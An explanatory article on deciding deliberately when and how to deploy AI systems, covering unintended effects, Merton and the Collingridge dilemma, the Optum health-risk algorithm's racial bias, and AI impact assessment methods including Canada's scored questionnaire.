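# Deliberate deployment of AI systems: intended and unintended effects, impact assessment, and the design of guidelines

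## What does it mean to deploy an AI system deliberately?

Deliberate deployment is the idea that the people who build and field an AI system should consciously decide whether, when, where, how and for whom to deploy it, and should look for unintended effects before and after release. The idea is older than AI. Sociologists have studied the unintended results of planned action since at least the 1930s, and scholars of technology have argued since 1980 over whether a society can steer an invention before its effects appear. Since the late 2010s, governments, research institutes and companies have written the idea into procedures for AI.

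Some writers call this quality "intentionality", which here means the deliberateness of people and organisations, not the goals of an AI system or the philosophical notion of aboutness. *Failures in the Loop* (2024), an editorial in an engineering journal on technology and society, applies the word to human decision-making. It argues that even when no human supervises each step a system takes, somebody chose to start it. Often that choice is hard to recognise or date, because a manager copied a competitor or a trial became permanent without anyone noticing.

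### Who deploys what

Deployment means using an AI system on real people or real tasks. A limited pilot counts if its results have real consequences. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, however, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, temporary testing in real-world conditions does not amount to putting a system into service, provided the test meets the Act's requirements. This legal distinction matters little to the people affected, which is a reason to prefer the wider definition.

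Deployment can also happen out of public view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science of AI risk, distinguishes external deployment, for customers or the public, from internal deployment, where a company uses a system itself. It also distinguishes deploying a system from releasing a model, the trained program at the system's core. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, filters and web access.

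For example, a medical clinic whose phone lines jam every morning might use a software company's AI system to answer calls and book appointments. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds the system, and the clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. If the company also used the system to answer its own calls, it would be both. The system may also run on a general-purpose model built by another developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines these two kinds of developer separately. It also distinguishes users from "affected stakeholders", who are indirectly affected by an AI system's outputs. The clinic's callers are users, while a patient who never spoke to the system but walks in to find the day's appointments gone is an affected stakeholder.

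Finally, a guideline is any written rule for deployment decisions, from a company's internal standard to a government directive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several. The risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for an explicit go/no-go approval in which reviewers check performance and risk thresholds. A Chinese framework grades systems by how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it will be deployed. The EU's rules on real-world tests of high-risk systems require registration, participants' consent and a plan for withdrawal.

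### Five decisions

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), protocols for deployment decisions determine "whether, how, and under what conditions" a developer releases a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Splitting "conditions" into time, place and people gives five decisions, all of which the clinic faces.

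The clinic first has to decide *whether* to deploy the system, which is only a decision if it could still choose not to. It could instead hire a second receptionist for the morning rush or put a booking form on its website. *When* to deploy depends partly on the time of year, since the middle of flu season is a bad time to learn that the system mishears people with blocked noses. It also depends on evidence, and the clinic might wait until the developer can show results from similar practices.

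*Where* means the setting in which the system operates. A system that suits the clinic's routine booking line may be dangerous on the out-of-hours line, which people ring with chest pain. *How* covers the system's powers and safeguards. It might book appointments outright or only propose a slot for a receptionist to confirm, and callers might or might not be able to reach a human. The clinic could also choose a staged release, opening the system to callers in steps and deciding after each step whether to continue.

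The clinic still has to decide whom the system is for. Adults who want a routine appointment are easy to serve. Parents of sick infants and callers who need an interpreter are harder, and if the clinic leaves them out, it has to keep another line open for them.

The answers depend on one another. A clinic may reasonably use the system for routine bookings if a receptionist confirms each slot, and for nothing else. The decisions also fall to different organisations. The developer chooses whether to sell to clinics, while the clinic chooses which line to connect, and each can assume that the other has thought about the infants.

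Deployments with higher stakes need more thought. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, contrasts an algorithm that detects spam with one that detects cancer in blood samples. The guide recommends scrutiny in proportion to the stakes, but adds that every project has some social effect, if only because it draws money and attention away from other things.

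### Intended, unintended and unforeseen effects

An intended effect is one that somebody aimed at, such as the clinic's callers getting through within a minute. An unintended effect is one that nobody aimed at, even if someone foresaw it. If the clinic's manager expects some older patients to struggle with an automated voice, dislikes this, and goes ahead anyway with a bypass for them, their difficulty is foreseen but unintended.

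Suppose patients discover, and tell each other, that they can get a same-day appointment by using the words "getting worse". Within a few months, people who describe their symptoms plainly are waiting longer than people who know the phrase. If nobody had predicted this when the clinic decided, it is an unforeseen effect, a kind of unintended effect that the manager never had the chance to weigh.

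An effect that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. Perhaps anyone who had worked the front desk would have guessed this one if asked. If the receptionists did guess it but the manager never heard, then the effect was foreseen, and the failure was that their knowledge didn't reach the person making the decision. An impact assessment is meant to help with both problems. It is a structured process for describing a system, predicting its effects on people, and choosing and recording responses. Those who judge such cases afterwards risk hindsight bias, which *Failures in the Loop* warns about. This is the tendency to blame people for outcomes that they may have had no way to foresee.

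None of these terms implies that an effect is good or bad. A company that designs an app to be addictive intends the harm, or at least the behaviour that causes it, while some unintended effects are welcome.

Two further terms describe use rather than effect. A system's intended purpose is the use, users and setting that the developer specifies for it. The legal definition that the European Commission reproduces covers the developer's advertising and sales material as well as its instructions, so cautious wording in a manual does not override broader claims in a brochure. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The clinic's system is for booking, but callers will also tell it their symptoms and ask whether to worry, and some may have their own AI assistants ring it repeatedly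 until a slot comes free.

Misuse in this sense need not involve wrongdoing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "malicious use" for intentionally causing harm, and the anxious caller intends no harm. The legal outlet CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but an employee of one customer uses it to screen CVs. This gives the system a new purpose that could make it high-risk under EU law, and the employee's company could unknowingly take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. A ban like this one is also decent evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse.

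Both terms are harder to apply to general-purpose systems, because what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the product it is built into. Ziosi and colleagues judge that frameworks for anticipating misuse of these systems are still immature.

### Why planned action goes astray

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of unforeseen effects in a 1936 essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He asked why people who are trying to achieve something so often bring about something else as well, and he named five sources of these effects.

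Ignorance is an obvious cause of unintended effects. People act on incomplete knowledge, sometimes because nobody could know more and sometimes because they would rather spend their time on something other than finding out. AI developers face this problem in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls open-ended domains, where there are so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A public phone line is an example.

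In cases of error, people have information but misjudge it. Merton emphasized the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A system that performed well on recorded calls from a city hospital may do badly with a rural clinic's callers, whose speech and requests were not in its training data. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution failure. The same review describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. A buyer who assumes that a system will perform as well in use as it did in tests is making the kind of error Merton described.

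Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider the others. A clinic manager with forty people on hold at eight in the morning is in this position, as is a company under pressure to cut costs. *Failures in the Loop* cites AI's electricity consumption as a drawback that users and policymakers can overlook when they attend only to the benefits.

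Basic values can also lead people to overlook consequences, because those who believe an action is right in itself may feel no need to ask what follows from it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose demand for hard work and self-denial led people to accumulate wealth, which in time undermined the self-denial. In AI, openness can be such a value. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that the developers of popular open video generators rarely reported, in their technical papers, on the risk that people would make sexual images of others without consent, or on measures against it. A developer who considers openness a duty has one less reason to look for such risks, though haste or cost could explain the omissions equally well.

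The last source, the self-defeating prediction, occurs only in human affairs. A public forecast becomes part of the situation it describes. Merton gave the example of Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer, which he said helped spur the labour organising that slowed the process. Similarly, if the clinic's system predicts that Tuesday afternoons will be quiet and tells callers this, many may choose that time and make it busy. More data about past Tuesdays would not prevent this, because the clinic would need to predict how callers would respond to the forecast.

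### The Collingridge dilemma

Merton's sources explain why people fail to foresee consequences at a given moment. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described how the problem changes over time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

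Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen that leaded petrol would become a public problem, or how cars would affect the air and social life. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) attributes this difficulty to growing interdependence, which means that people can't change one developed technology without changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that people also acquire a stake in keeping things as they are.

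The clinic goes through a small version of this. In the first month, it can switch the system off in an afternoon. After two years, switching it off is much harder because the receptionists have left, the system is connected to the patient records, and callers have forgotten there was another way to book. A developer that releases open weights has even less time to reverse its decision, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

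Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than expecting better forecasting to solve the problem. People could then discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of the argument.

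Croy found that this advice requires some of the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, because somebody has to pay for monitoring and for keeping alternatives available. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor it or known that it was worth buying. Croy's answer is that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could say far more about the likely effects of electric cars than people in 1908 could say about cars, and with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing about the effects and learning about them too late.

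The historical record supports this, at least for physical hazards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators have often managed new technologies well when the harm arose in a familiar way, such as through pollutants from combustion, and that civil aviation became very safe through layers of built-in precaution. Control has been harder where the danger depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions. The clinic's callers with their magic phrase are an example of the first, since the software did not malfunction and foreseeing the problem would have required thinking about how patients would behave.

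## Why should developers decide deliberately, and what speaks against it?

The case for deliberate deployment is an argument about who can prevent harm, and when they can do so most cheaply. It has five premises:

1. Developers and deployers control whether and how a system goes into use.
2. Many of the harms that AI systems cause follow from choices that people make before release.
3. People can foresee some of these harms at reasonable cost.
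4. Changing course costs less before other people depend on the system.
5. Those who could have foreseen a harm share responsibility for it.

If all five premises hold, developers and deployers ought to look for harms before release and let what they find affect the decision. The first four make looking early worthwhile, and the fifth makes it a duty. The words "many" and "some" make the argument easier to defend, but they leave open how much effort it justifies in a given case.

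### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products in "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations", reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

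The team had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th whether the programme would help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

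To estimate how this gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of medical need. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Because of this gap, the software's predictions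 understated how sick Black patients were, even when they were accurate about spending.

A common test for bias is calibration. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], meaning Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. At the median score, a year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the software is roughly calibrated for cost, but it is not calibrated for illness.

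To isolate the cause, the team trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target, the quantity a model learns to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
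| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predictive performance changed by only a few percentage points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled. Because the models differed only in their target, the choice of target must have caused the change. Other choices may matter too, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines, for the same problem, how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score selects.

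The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to put an improved predictor into a future version.

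New York regulators called on Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold the software, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

### Who controls the choice?

The first premise holds in the Optum case, because the manufacturer chose the target and the hospital chose to use the score to allocate care. But inside a company, the people who review a system for ethical problems may have no say over whether to build it. David Gray Widder, a software engineering researcher, writes in Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* that such reviews often happen while engineers are building the system, long after a senior manager has agreed to build it for a particular client.

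Widder cites Greene and colleagues (2019), who analysed seven sets of ethical AI principles from technology companies and connected groups. They found that none included a call for companies to examine their business choices, such as whether to build a system at all, as closely as their design choices. To show why this matters, Widder describes a satirical academic article about a system that turns elderly people into milkshakes. The system still does this after its designers correct the racial and gender bias in how it selects people, explain how it works and let victims appeal against errors.

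Seven documents are a small sample, and a statement of principles is weak evidence of what a company does in its meetings. But the finding is compatible with the premise, because somebody made the business decision. The finding also suggests that a guideline covering only engineering will miss the most important decision.

Competition poses a harder problem because one company's caution can make things worse. A company may control its own releases and still have little influence over what reaches the public. Suppose a careful developer tests a product for six months while a careless rival starts selling at once. Hospitals buy the rival's product, so the careful developer loses money and influence, and patients get the worse system.

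This objection holds only if a rival can replace most of what the careful developer holds back, and if caution loses the developer customers. In the Optum case, the better target needed no new statistical technique, and the researchers hoped that a change by an industry leader would prompt other manufacturers to follow. Many deployers are not in a race. A clinic that waits until after flu season to automate its phone line is unlikely to lose patients to a clinic that automates sooner.

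Both conditions may hold among developers of the most capable models. If they do, the objection defeats the case for one developer holding back while its rivals do not. It also strengthens the case for common rules, because no developer can gain an advantage through carelessness if its rivals are bound by the same rules and so is it.

### Harms that start before release

Systems that never worked properly support the second premise. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, 2022) argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that debates about ethics tend to skip the question of whether they do. "Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems" (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples, including the Epic Sepsis Model, which US hospitals widely used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested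 the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could have discovered this by testing the model on its own records before switching on the alerts. Buyers have good reason to run such tests, because a vendor's performance figures usually come from a different population.

Angelina Wang and colleagues go further in "Against Predictive Optimization", arguing that some systems should not exist even if they predict fairly well. Predictive optimisation means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about them based on that prediction. They examined eight applications, including predicting reoffending. They objected, among other things, that a measurable target rarely matches the real goal, that a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision, and that people have trouble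 contesting the result. They found that redesign does not easily remove these problems, and concluded that developers should have to show that deployment is not harmful.

Obermeyer and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that biases in the target are fixable. Their 84% reduction is good evidence for this, but it addresses only one of Wang's criticisms. The care programmes also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra help, and fixing the target so that the software predicts sickness better does not show whether they will. A patient may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, while a healthier one might avoid a hospital stay.

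However, some evidence suggests that choices made before release can matter little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers saw an algorithmic score beside each application. The researchers built two models that were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score to show. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

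However, the two models shared the same inputs and target, and the university, unlike the hospital, did not use the scores as cut-offs. The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Human discretion can also add to a harm. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky under which judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

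Leslie distinguishes between two kinds of intention. "Intention-in-design" is an active awareness of the human purposes that go into building a system, such as when a team turns a goal into a target. "Intention-in-application" concerns the purposes of the person who uses the system in a particular case. When one person does the whole job, that person has both intentions, which is part of why others can hold them to account. With an AI system, the two intentions belong to different people, and the system's calculation comes between them.

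Leslie's example is a system that predicts risk to children. Its designers might want to predict child safety but use a measurable substitute, such as whether the authorities removed a child from home within a certain time. A social worker who sees a high score based partly on welfare and mental health records has to work out what those records mean for this family. Developers can improve the substitute by deciding carefully before release, but the social worker will still have to interpret the records.

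### How much can anyone foresee?

A sceptic about the third premise could cite the Optum case. The manufacturer had a reputation as an industry leader. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost. A conscientious developer who checked the software's cost predictions for racial bias would have found almost none. If capable people with ample data missed the problem, telling developers to think harder may achieve little. Amsterdam took great care over a welfare model and still met surprises in the pilot.

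However, it was already public knowledge that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Researchers had known this for at least two decades. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests how the people involved could each have missed its significance. The data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access would affect a measure based on cost, the compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and the clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment. This is conjecture, but if it is right, a conversation between the three groups might have prevented the failure.

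The check does not necessarily require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets, which its developers tried on this same problem. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the target with the least bias. They already knew what they were looking for, so the result is better evidence of how much data it takes to check a suspected problem than of how likely developers are to suspect one.

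The objection therefore shows that forethought is not enough. But the case for deciding deliberately would fail only if developers could foresee almost no serious harms, and the Optum case is poor evidence for that. Harms that nobody can foresee are also a reason to release a system in steps and watch what happens.

The effects of general-purpose models are harder to foresee. A hospital risk score does one job, whereas a language model might draft a complaint, explain a diagnosis and write a wedding speech within an hour. The language model's developer cannot list all its uses, let alone work out whom each one affects. If deliberate deployment requires a purpose to assess, it may seem not to apply to such a model.

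But a tool with many possible uses can have one that is easy to predict. Widder notes that nearly all deepfakes online are pornography made without the consent of the people shown, most of them women. Anyone releasing a tool that puts one person's face on another's body can foresee this use, even if they can't foresee the others.

A general model also gains a specific purpose when an organisation puts it to work. Liu and colleagues apply their analysis to any predictive system that institutions use in decisions about people, whether or not it uses generative AI. A hospital that asks a chatbot to rank patients by need has given it a purpose, and can compare the ranking with the patients' actual health, as Obermeyer's team did. With general models, much of the work therefore moves from developers to deployers. When people use a chatbot privately, no deploying organisation can do this work,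 so the developer has to rely on broad safeguards and on watching for patterns of misuse.

### What does waiting cost?

The fourth premise comes from the Collingridge dilemma, in which control gets harder as knowledge improves. The Optum case supports it only partly. Hospitals across the country were already using the software, yet the manufacturer could test a better target without rebuilding the rest. Correcting the software was fairly easy, but it came too late for patients who should have been offered extra nursing through the programme in 2013.

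Discovery was also slow, because companies usually keep such algorithms secret and Obermeyer's team needed unusual access to the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health. A delay in correcting an algorithm may therefore do patients great harm while barely affecting the developer, which is a reason not to leave the timing entirely to developers.

Deliberation also harms people if it delays a system that would have helped them. Liu and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose introduction coincided with a fall in deaths, though before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-assisted advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Some students in the control group presumably left without a degree that the advising would have helped them get. Such harms are easy to overlook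 because nobody can show that the delay harmed a particular student.

Existing practice may also be worse than it looks. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. Johnson and Zhang studied the rules for who gets priority for housing vouchers and found a loose mix of values, such as rewarding local ties and helping people whom officials regard as the deserving poor, with no formal connection to any particular housing outcome. An agency that puts off using an algorithm keeps rules like these, which may never have been assessed.

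The best reply is that delaying a system withholds a benefit only if the system provides one. The trial showed Georgia State that its advising worked. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out suggested weak effects or none, so a year's delay there would probably have deprived pupils of little. A developer who wants to skip testing in order to help people sooner is assuming that the system helps, which is what the test would check.

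When there is good evidence of benefit, developers can weigh the harm a delay would cause against the harm it would prevent. If a warning system is likely to save two lives a month, a three-month assessment has to prevent enough harm to outweigh six deaths. A hospital can reduce the harm from delay by starting on one ward while the assessment continues. This objection shows that the rule "when in doubt, don't deploy" is wrong to treat the status quo as harmless. Developers should still deploy deliberately, since keeping the old system is also a decision that people can make well or badly.

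### Who answers for the result?

Under the fifth premise, people are responsible for harms they could have foreseen, even if they did not. If only actual foresight counted, a company could avoid responsibility by never looking for harms, while a team that ran a thorough assessment would be held responsible. What someone could have foreseen depends on their role and resources, so a manufacturer with millions of patient records has less excuse than a doctor who sees only a number on a screen.

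Regulators may hold companies responsible even for harms they did not foresee. The heads of New York's health and financial services departments wrote that the Optum software's discriminatory results were unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. This standard is stricter than the fifth premise, and it gives companies a practical reason to look for harms even if they reject the moral argument.

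Leslie argues that AI systems cannot be held to account, so people have to answer for every stage of designing and using them. The guide prioritises "anticipatory accountability", which covers decisions before the system affects anyone, over "remedial accountability", which covers explanations and corrections afterwards. This fits the hospital case, where a correction could help future patients but did little for those the programme had already passed over.

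The remaining objection is that a developer's good intentions do not bind anyone else. The free software movement defends the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and Widder found that open-source contributors use similar ideas to disclaim responsibility. They see themselves as providing a neutral tool and leave ethics to the users, whom they often never meet. Someone could then use a score meant for hospital budgeting to decide who gets a nurse. Users can also frustrate a good purpose by not using the system. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker.

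This does limit what a developer can promise, and it makes deployers responsible for uses that the developer could not reasonably expect. But a tool is rarely neutral. Widder compares guns with frisbees. A determined person might kill someone with a frisbee, but its designers made that difficult. Software developers can likewise add restrictions that make harmful uses harder and less common, even if a skilled user can get round them. They can also prohibit certain uses in their licences, or decline to work for a particular client.

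The objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot then recall the copies. But being unable to control later users is a reason for the developer to take more care over the release, since that is its last decision about those copies.

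## How does an impact assessment work, step by step?

Developers and deployers who accept a duty to look for harms before release need a method that other people can check, and the standard one is an impact assessment. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) quotes a professional association's definition of impact assessment as considering a plan's implications while people can still modify "(or even, if appropriate, abandon)" it. A clinic that starts its assessment after signing a three-year contract is too late by this definition.

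### From environmental law to AI

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that wants to build a dam has to describe the likely damage and the alternatives to the dam. It must let other people read these findings, but the Act does not require it to choose the least damaging alternative.

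Governments and companies later extended the idea to social effects, human rights and privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), Canada's rules on automated decisions took effect in April 2019 and made an assessment compulsory for algorithms. The EU AI Act similarly requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

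The method does not fit AI systems well. Stahl and colleagues note that traditional assessments assume a static object, while AI systems change as they take in new data. A dam, for example, mostly stays the same once built. The effects of an AI system also depend on how a particular organisation uses it, and the developer may never see that use.

In 2021, Stahl and colleagues searched four academic databases and three search engines, and wrote to 242 organisations for more documents. They narrowed 181 documents to 38 that gave practical instructions for assessing AI. Academic institutions had produced 16 of these, while companies or industry bodies had produced only five. The 38 guides were similar in much of their procedure but less so in its content. The team combined them into a baseline process that an organisation can adapt.

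### The common steps

The process starts when somebody plans to build or use an AI system. The organisation names an owner for the system and an owner for the assessment. In a small clinic the manager might be both, which creates a conflict of interest if the manager urgently needs the phones answered. Some of the 38 guides warn about this.

The assessment's owner then writes down what the system is for, how it works and what good it should do. The clinic might write that the software answers the booking line to cut callers' time on hold from twelve minutes to one. If some patients later start waiting longer for their appointments, a statement this precise makes it clear that this was not the aim.

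Screening determines whether a full assessment is worthwhile. Stahl and colleagues propose that the owner ask whether the system will have a social impact, and they allow the assessment to end early if it merely improves an existing process. But answering this question requires the result of an assessment that nobody has done yet. The manager could honestly answer that the software does what the receptionists did, only faster. The assessment would then end before anyone considered whether callers might learn to say "getting worse".

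Screening by type of system avoids this guesswork. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, which cover algorithmic decision-making systems, include one list of systems that always need an assessment and another of systems that do not. A list can still miss a dangerous class of systems, because somebody has to recognise the danger before adding it.

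Next, the team identifies the groups that the system may affect and finds people who can legitimately speak for them. The clinic's list would include callers, receptionists, doctors and patients who walk in. Stahl and colleagues want the team to consult these people at every later step. Consulting them is probably the clinic's best chance of foreseeing the trick with the magic phrase, because a receptionist who has answered the phones for ten years knows, unlike the software's developer, which words get a same-day slot.

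To predict effects, the team lists the issues the system could raise, such as safety, discrimination or environmental damage, and chooses a measure for each. As an example, Stahl and colleagues cite Berk's (2017) study of a parole board that used machine-learning forecasts. Berk asked whether the forecasts changed the proportion or the kinds of prisoners the board released, and how they affected later arrests. The board had introduced the forecasts gradually, so Berk could compare cases with and without them.

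Such measures can also reveal effects that nobody predicted, if they are broad enough. A clinic that tracks only hold times and booking errors may see both improve while plain-spoken patients wait longer to see a doctor. If it also tracks appointment waiting times for different groups of patients, it may notice a change before it knows the cause.

The team then rates each predicted effect. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a tool mainly for officials who buy AI systems, gives detailed instructions for this. The team judges separately how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Severity combines the harm's scale (how grave it is, from minor to catastrophic), scope (whom it affects and for how long) and remediability (how easily those people could return to their earlier situation).

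At the clinic, some older patients will almost certainly struggle with an automated voice, but the harm is minor and a receptionist can put it right. It is much less likely that a caller with chest pain will end up on the booking line, but that caller could die. UNESCO asks teams to give priority to harms that are very severe or that a late response could not repair, so the clinic should address the risk to callers with chest pain first. UNESCO concedes that severity ratings are relative and depend partly on the team's arbitrary judgement, and Stahl and colleagues also found that grading can be highly subjective.

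For each serious effect, the team chooses a mitigation, which might be technical, such as correcting bias in the training data, or organisational, such as training staff or giving people a way to complain. The clinic could have the software put any caller who mentions chest pain straight through to a person. Stahl and colleagues expect teams to work out many of the detailed responses only once the system is in use and its consequences are clearer, which is a reason to keep the early stages of a release small.

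Then somebody has to decide whether to go ahead, a step that is easily overlooked. In their written account, Stahl and colleagues move from mitigations to an action plan, which suits a project that everyone already expects to continue. But even a system that should not be built, such as the satirical one for turning elderly people into milkshakes, could have an excellent action plan. Most of the 38 guides open with the benefits of AI and treat assessment as a way to secure them, and Stahl and colleagues worry that this stifles debate about whether the world would be better off without some systems.

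Finally, the organisation publishes as much of the assessment as it can and monitors the system until retiring it. The team should return to the relevant step whenever there are new technologies, new laws or unexpected consequences. It can add unforeseen effects to the assessment at this stage, provided that somebody notices them and tells the assessment's owner.

Stahl and colleagues say that the aim of an impact assessment is less to predict consequences precisely than to make people reflect on them. That aim is sensible, given how hard prediction is, but it fits poorly with assessments like Canada's, which convert the answers into a number and attach legal requirements to it.

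### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines administrative decisions as those that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) calls the assessment "checklist-style". An earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes.

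It has since grown. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026, gives the current scoring:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
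| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Points belong to particular answers. In its notes on the tool's code, the Government of Canada gives an example in which "yes" is worth three points and "no" is worth none. Adding up the points for the risk questions gives the raw impact score, R, and adding up those for the mitigation questions gives the mitigation score, M. The current score, C, then depends on whether M reaches 80% of its maximum:

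- If M is below 80% of 77, C = R.
- If M is 80% of 77 or more, C = 0.85 × R.

Dividing C by 169 gives a percentage, which sets the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

The level determines what else the department must do. One published result in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 under an older version of the tool. The system was at Level I even without a deduction, so it needed no peer review or notice to the people affected, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement. The Government of Canada requires peer review from Level II upwards, and the requirements for review and human involvement become stricter at higher levels. Some duties apply at every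 level, including consulting legal services, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

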